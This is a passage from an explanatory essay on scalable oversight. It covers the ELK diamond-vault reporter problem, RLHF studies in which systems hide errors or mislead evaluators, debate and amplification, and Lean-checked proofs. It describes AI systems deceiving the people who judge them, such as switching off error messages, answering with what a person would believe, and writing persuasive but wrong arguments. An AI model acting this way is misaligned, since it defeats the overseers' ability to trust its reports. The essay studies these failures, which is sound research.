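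| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | "still there" | "still there" | "still there" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | "gone" | "gone" | "gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a false picture | "gone" | "still there" | "still there" |

The argument that asking people can't solve this goes as follows:

1. People can reliably label only the cases they understand, such as those in the first two rows.
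2. In those cases, a person's conclusion is the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and fit the data equally well.
3. The reporters disagree only if a person watching the video would be mistaken.
4. So any question that separates the reporters is one that the person will get wrong.
5. The person's wrong answer is exactly what the human simulator predicts. A learner that trusts the answer will therefore drop the direct translator.

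This problem is worse than the one Machery raised about thought experiments, because every case that separates the hypotheses is harder to judge than the tank under cloud. The learner could reverse people's answers about the plywood cut-outs, but it can't do that here without already knowing which videos deceive people.

The difficulty arises even when the concepts are clear. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only plain questions about the world, and anyone who learned that the diamond was gone would know how to answer.

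The argument leaves open which reporter training would produce. A network that learns to answer easy questions honestly might also answer hard ones honestly. But any mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't.

### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a situation in which it would fail. The method has to work however the AI thinks, and it can use only a little more computing than training the AI without it.

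Many of the proposals attack the first premise by getting correct labels for deceptive cases. For example, someone could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observers check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates these observers will get the label wrong.

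A reporter that simulates an extremely thorough observer, who checks for all hundred flaws, will answer correctly about them, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, which would extend the range of correct labels. But it may take much less computing to train a network to predict something than to explain it. Christiano and colleagues give protein folding as an example. The AI that runs the vault could then use physics that people had not had time to learn.

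Other proposals leave the labels alone and penalise the human simulator for how it works. The simulator has to model a person's whole understanding of the world, while the direct translator only has to look up a few facts, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. This fails if the AI represents the world as atoms, because finding a diamond among the atoms could be more complicated than simulating a person.

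A cleverer penalty uses the order in which the AI works things out. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at noon and the false picture tears at three. The direct translator can answer as soon as the AI has worked out what happens at noon, but the human simulator needs the whole video. Training could therefore penalise reporters that wait for the later computations. But a competent thief will tamper with the camera first. From then on, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even if the thief hasn't yet decided whether to take it, so a reporter that answers "still there" at that point is faster than an honest one.

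Training could also compare answers across videos. A reporter is probably simulating a person if it mentions tampering when the false picture is torn, but never when an almost identical one is intact. However, a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues admit that this objection is far from conclusive, and that some penalty on computing time might still work.

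Under their standard, a single conceivable failure is enough to reject a method, so the failures they describe are weak evidence about what would happen in practice. Christiano himself put the chance that a method meeting this standard exists at perhaps 50%.

### Judging an installation by its log

People's limited view can cause trouble even in a very simple task. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pieces of a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. In their example, an assistant installs a graphics card driver and then tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card. The person sees only a log, and the assistant can switch off error messages.

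In one version, the driver is worth 1 point to the person and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides the error. The total is therefore 1 − 5 = −4 for a visible failure and 1 − 6 = −5 for a hidden one.

After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver. The person can't tell whether the assistant stopped there, which would be worth 1, or hid a failure, which would be worth −5. If both seem equally likely, the person values the log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. That is higher than −4, so the assistant learns to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. Honesty would score higher only if the person were more than 83% sure of a hidden failure.

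A system that expects people to underrate it may also waste effort proving what it has done, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They proved that if what people see depends only on what happened, and their feedback leads the system to a policy that isn't the best one, that policy must show at least one of these two faults.

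Knowing exactly what the person saw and believed might help a learner, but it isn't always enough. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off. A person who sees that log thinks it equally likely that they were on or off. The numbers in the last column are made up to fit the same feedback.

| What happened | What it is really worth | What the learner might infer |
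|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, messages on | 11 | 1 |
| CUDA installed, messages off | 11 | 21 |
| **Average for the "success" log** | **11** | **11** |
| CUDA failed, messages on | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, messages off | −5 | −5 |
| Driver only | 1 | 1 |
| **Average result of trying with messages on** | **3.5** | **−1.5** |
| **Average result of trying with messages off** | **3** | **8** |

Someone with the values in the last column would give the same feedback on every pair of logs, so even unlimited comparisons couldn't distinguish the two reward functions. Yet leaving error messages on earns more reward than switching them off under the first function, and less under the second.

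In simulations of four such situations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that accounted for the person's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck.

The learner could separate these two reward functions by describing two successful installations, one with error messages on and one with them off, and asking which the person would prefer. The person could answer without detecting anything. Someone would still have to find out which of the two the assistant actually did, and the log doesn't show that.

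*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes more use of this separation between what people value and what they notice. It mentions a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball, and praised the hand. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their praise to grasping instead of hovering.

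They also give an example about computer code. Suppose a person approves a program and gives it 3 points without noticing its security hole. If the person never notices a hole in any program, their feedback gives no information about holes, and a reward function that adds points for holes fits that feedback just as well as the right one. If the learner then shows the person an otherwise equivalent program with an obvious hole, and the person gives it −5, the learner can infer that a hole lowers a program's score by 8 points and that the first program also deserved −5.

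People therefore don't have to spot every hole, as long as they recognise one in some program. But the learner must be able to identify which programs have holes and which of those holes people missed. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained models for this, but they haven't tried it. Connecting those representations with human concepts is much the same problem as building the direct translator.

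### When wrong answers become more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes people worse at judging its output. Thirty-five people read a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

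The training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For questions, the stand-ins were reward models trained either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. A program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests.

| Task | Wrong output approved, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
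| Questions, trained on chatbot preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. On the questions in the first row, people did worse than chance. Some of the trained models' arguments contained invented statistics or quotations, and some of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

It is doubtful how much of this was due to RLHF as developers normally use it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three experiments and found no support for the original claim, though they concede in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their evidence isn't comprehensive. Still, people already approved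 between 30% and 47% of the wrong output before any RLHF.

Looking inside the model didn't help either. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had identified bad code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than chance on the models in this experiment.

### Giving the judge an easier question

People may be able to judge part of an outcome when they can't judge the whole. In Taylor and colleagues' example of a novel secretly copied from another book, a second system could search for the original and put matching passages side by side, so that the reader only has to compare them. Methods such as *iterated amplification* and *recursive reward modelling* extend this idea by splitting a task into smaller and smaller parts until people can evaluate each one directly.

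A model-written critique can help in the same way. Someone who would never find a security hole in a thousand lines of code may be able to confirm it once a critique points to the line and describes an attack. But these aids can only show that a flaw exists, not rule one out. A matching passage establishes that the novel is copied, but a search that finds no match may have missed the right book. Wen and colleagues point out that most tests of such aids haven't used subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones people most need help with.

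In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Each system is meant to expose the weakest point in the other's case, so that the person only has to judge that point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment on ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. The experiment compared people's answers after a debate with their earlier beliefs, so that people who already knew the answer wouldn't make the debate look effective.

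Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.03). On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so there is no evidence that the benefit carried over. People who were confident after the debate were right more often, but people still got more than 40% of the answers wrong after hearing both sides. When weaker language models acted as judges, the results ranged from a significant improvement to a loss of accuracy.

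The benefit may also shrink as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who compared ways of supervising a stronger system in four games. For a given difference in skill, debate was the most successful, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

Another obstacle is that people often see the system's answer before they get any help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of this situation and concludes that it is hard to give useful help to people who know that a system is usually, but not always, right. They may look for reasons to agree with the system. A designer could ask people for their own answer first, but that doesn't help if they have no idea what the answer is.

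Christiano and colleagues are more pessimistic about the hardest cases. They think people might not learn everything the vault's AI knows even if debate and amplification worked as well as anyone could hope. A debater can point out a reflection in the video that doesn't move when it should. But if the only sign of theft depends on physics that would take years to explain, the person has to trust what someone else says about it.

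### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics offers a much better way to make the question smaller. In 2019, the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a claim about how much faster quantum computers can be. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson welcomed the proof but admitted he hadn't yet studied it carefully. The proof turned out to be flawed, and the conjecture remained open for another seven years.

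In November 2026, an AI system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, as Aaronson reported that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*. The conjecture is roughly that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Experts have since read and understood the proof, but to know that it was correct, people only had to judge whether the statement in Lean was really the conjecture.

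Experts already rely partly on computer checks of proofs they haven't read. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a result about games played with quantum devices, and the stronger version became one of his favourite open problems. OpenAI later produced a proof of it. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he hadn't yet had a chance to look at the write-up but presumed the proof was correct, partly because there was reportedly a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

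Proof checking works so well because the checker doesn't depend on the system that found the proof. A more capable system can write a longer and stranger proof, but that doesn't make a false step any more likely to pass. In a debate, however, a more capable system may be better at persuading the judge.

The statement can still be wrong. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists, and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The proof would be valid, but the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. People may overlook this in a formal statement, as they did in the capture-the-flag experiment, but anyone who sees that 3, 1, 2 can become an empty list will notice something is missing.

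### Choosing between research proposals

Many important outcomes have no checker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals they preferred. The researchers could discuss disagreements and revise their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only labels given with strong confidence. Even for the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that an experienced researcher would match the label only 77% of the time. The best model they tested matched it 60% of the time.

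If the labels were correct and the other 23% of judgments were random errors, one expert's answer to an evenly balanced question would provide about 0.22 bits of information. But the labels are only what researchers preferred, so they would include any mistake the whole field shares.

The figure may understate what experts can do. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. More time would probably help, but a proposal can't be divided into parts to check as neatly as a theorem can. An expert can check whether an experiment has a control group, or whether somebody has already done it, but whether the project is worth doing depends on its results, which nobody knows yet.

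People can judge an outcome they only partly understand if they can check the rest without trusting the system that produced it. A theorem meets this condition, and so does a program if its requirements are complete enough for a formal proof. A copied novel meets it only once somebody finds the original. The cat picture with an encrypted message doesn't meet it for anyone without the key.

In the vault example, people know exactly what they want to happen to the diamond, so the only difficulty is telling whether it happened. Sometimes they can find out by opening the door, and the reporter can then learn from a correct label that people would never have given from the video alone. For research proposals, a learner could similarly ask experts to compare the results of pairs of finished projects. The experts would still have to use judgment, but they would no longer have to guess what the experiments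 would find.
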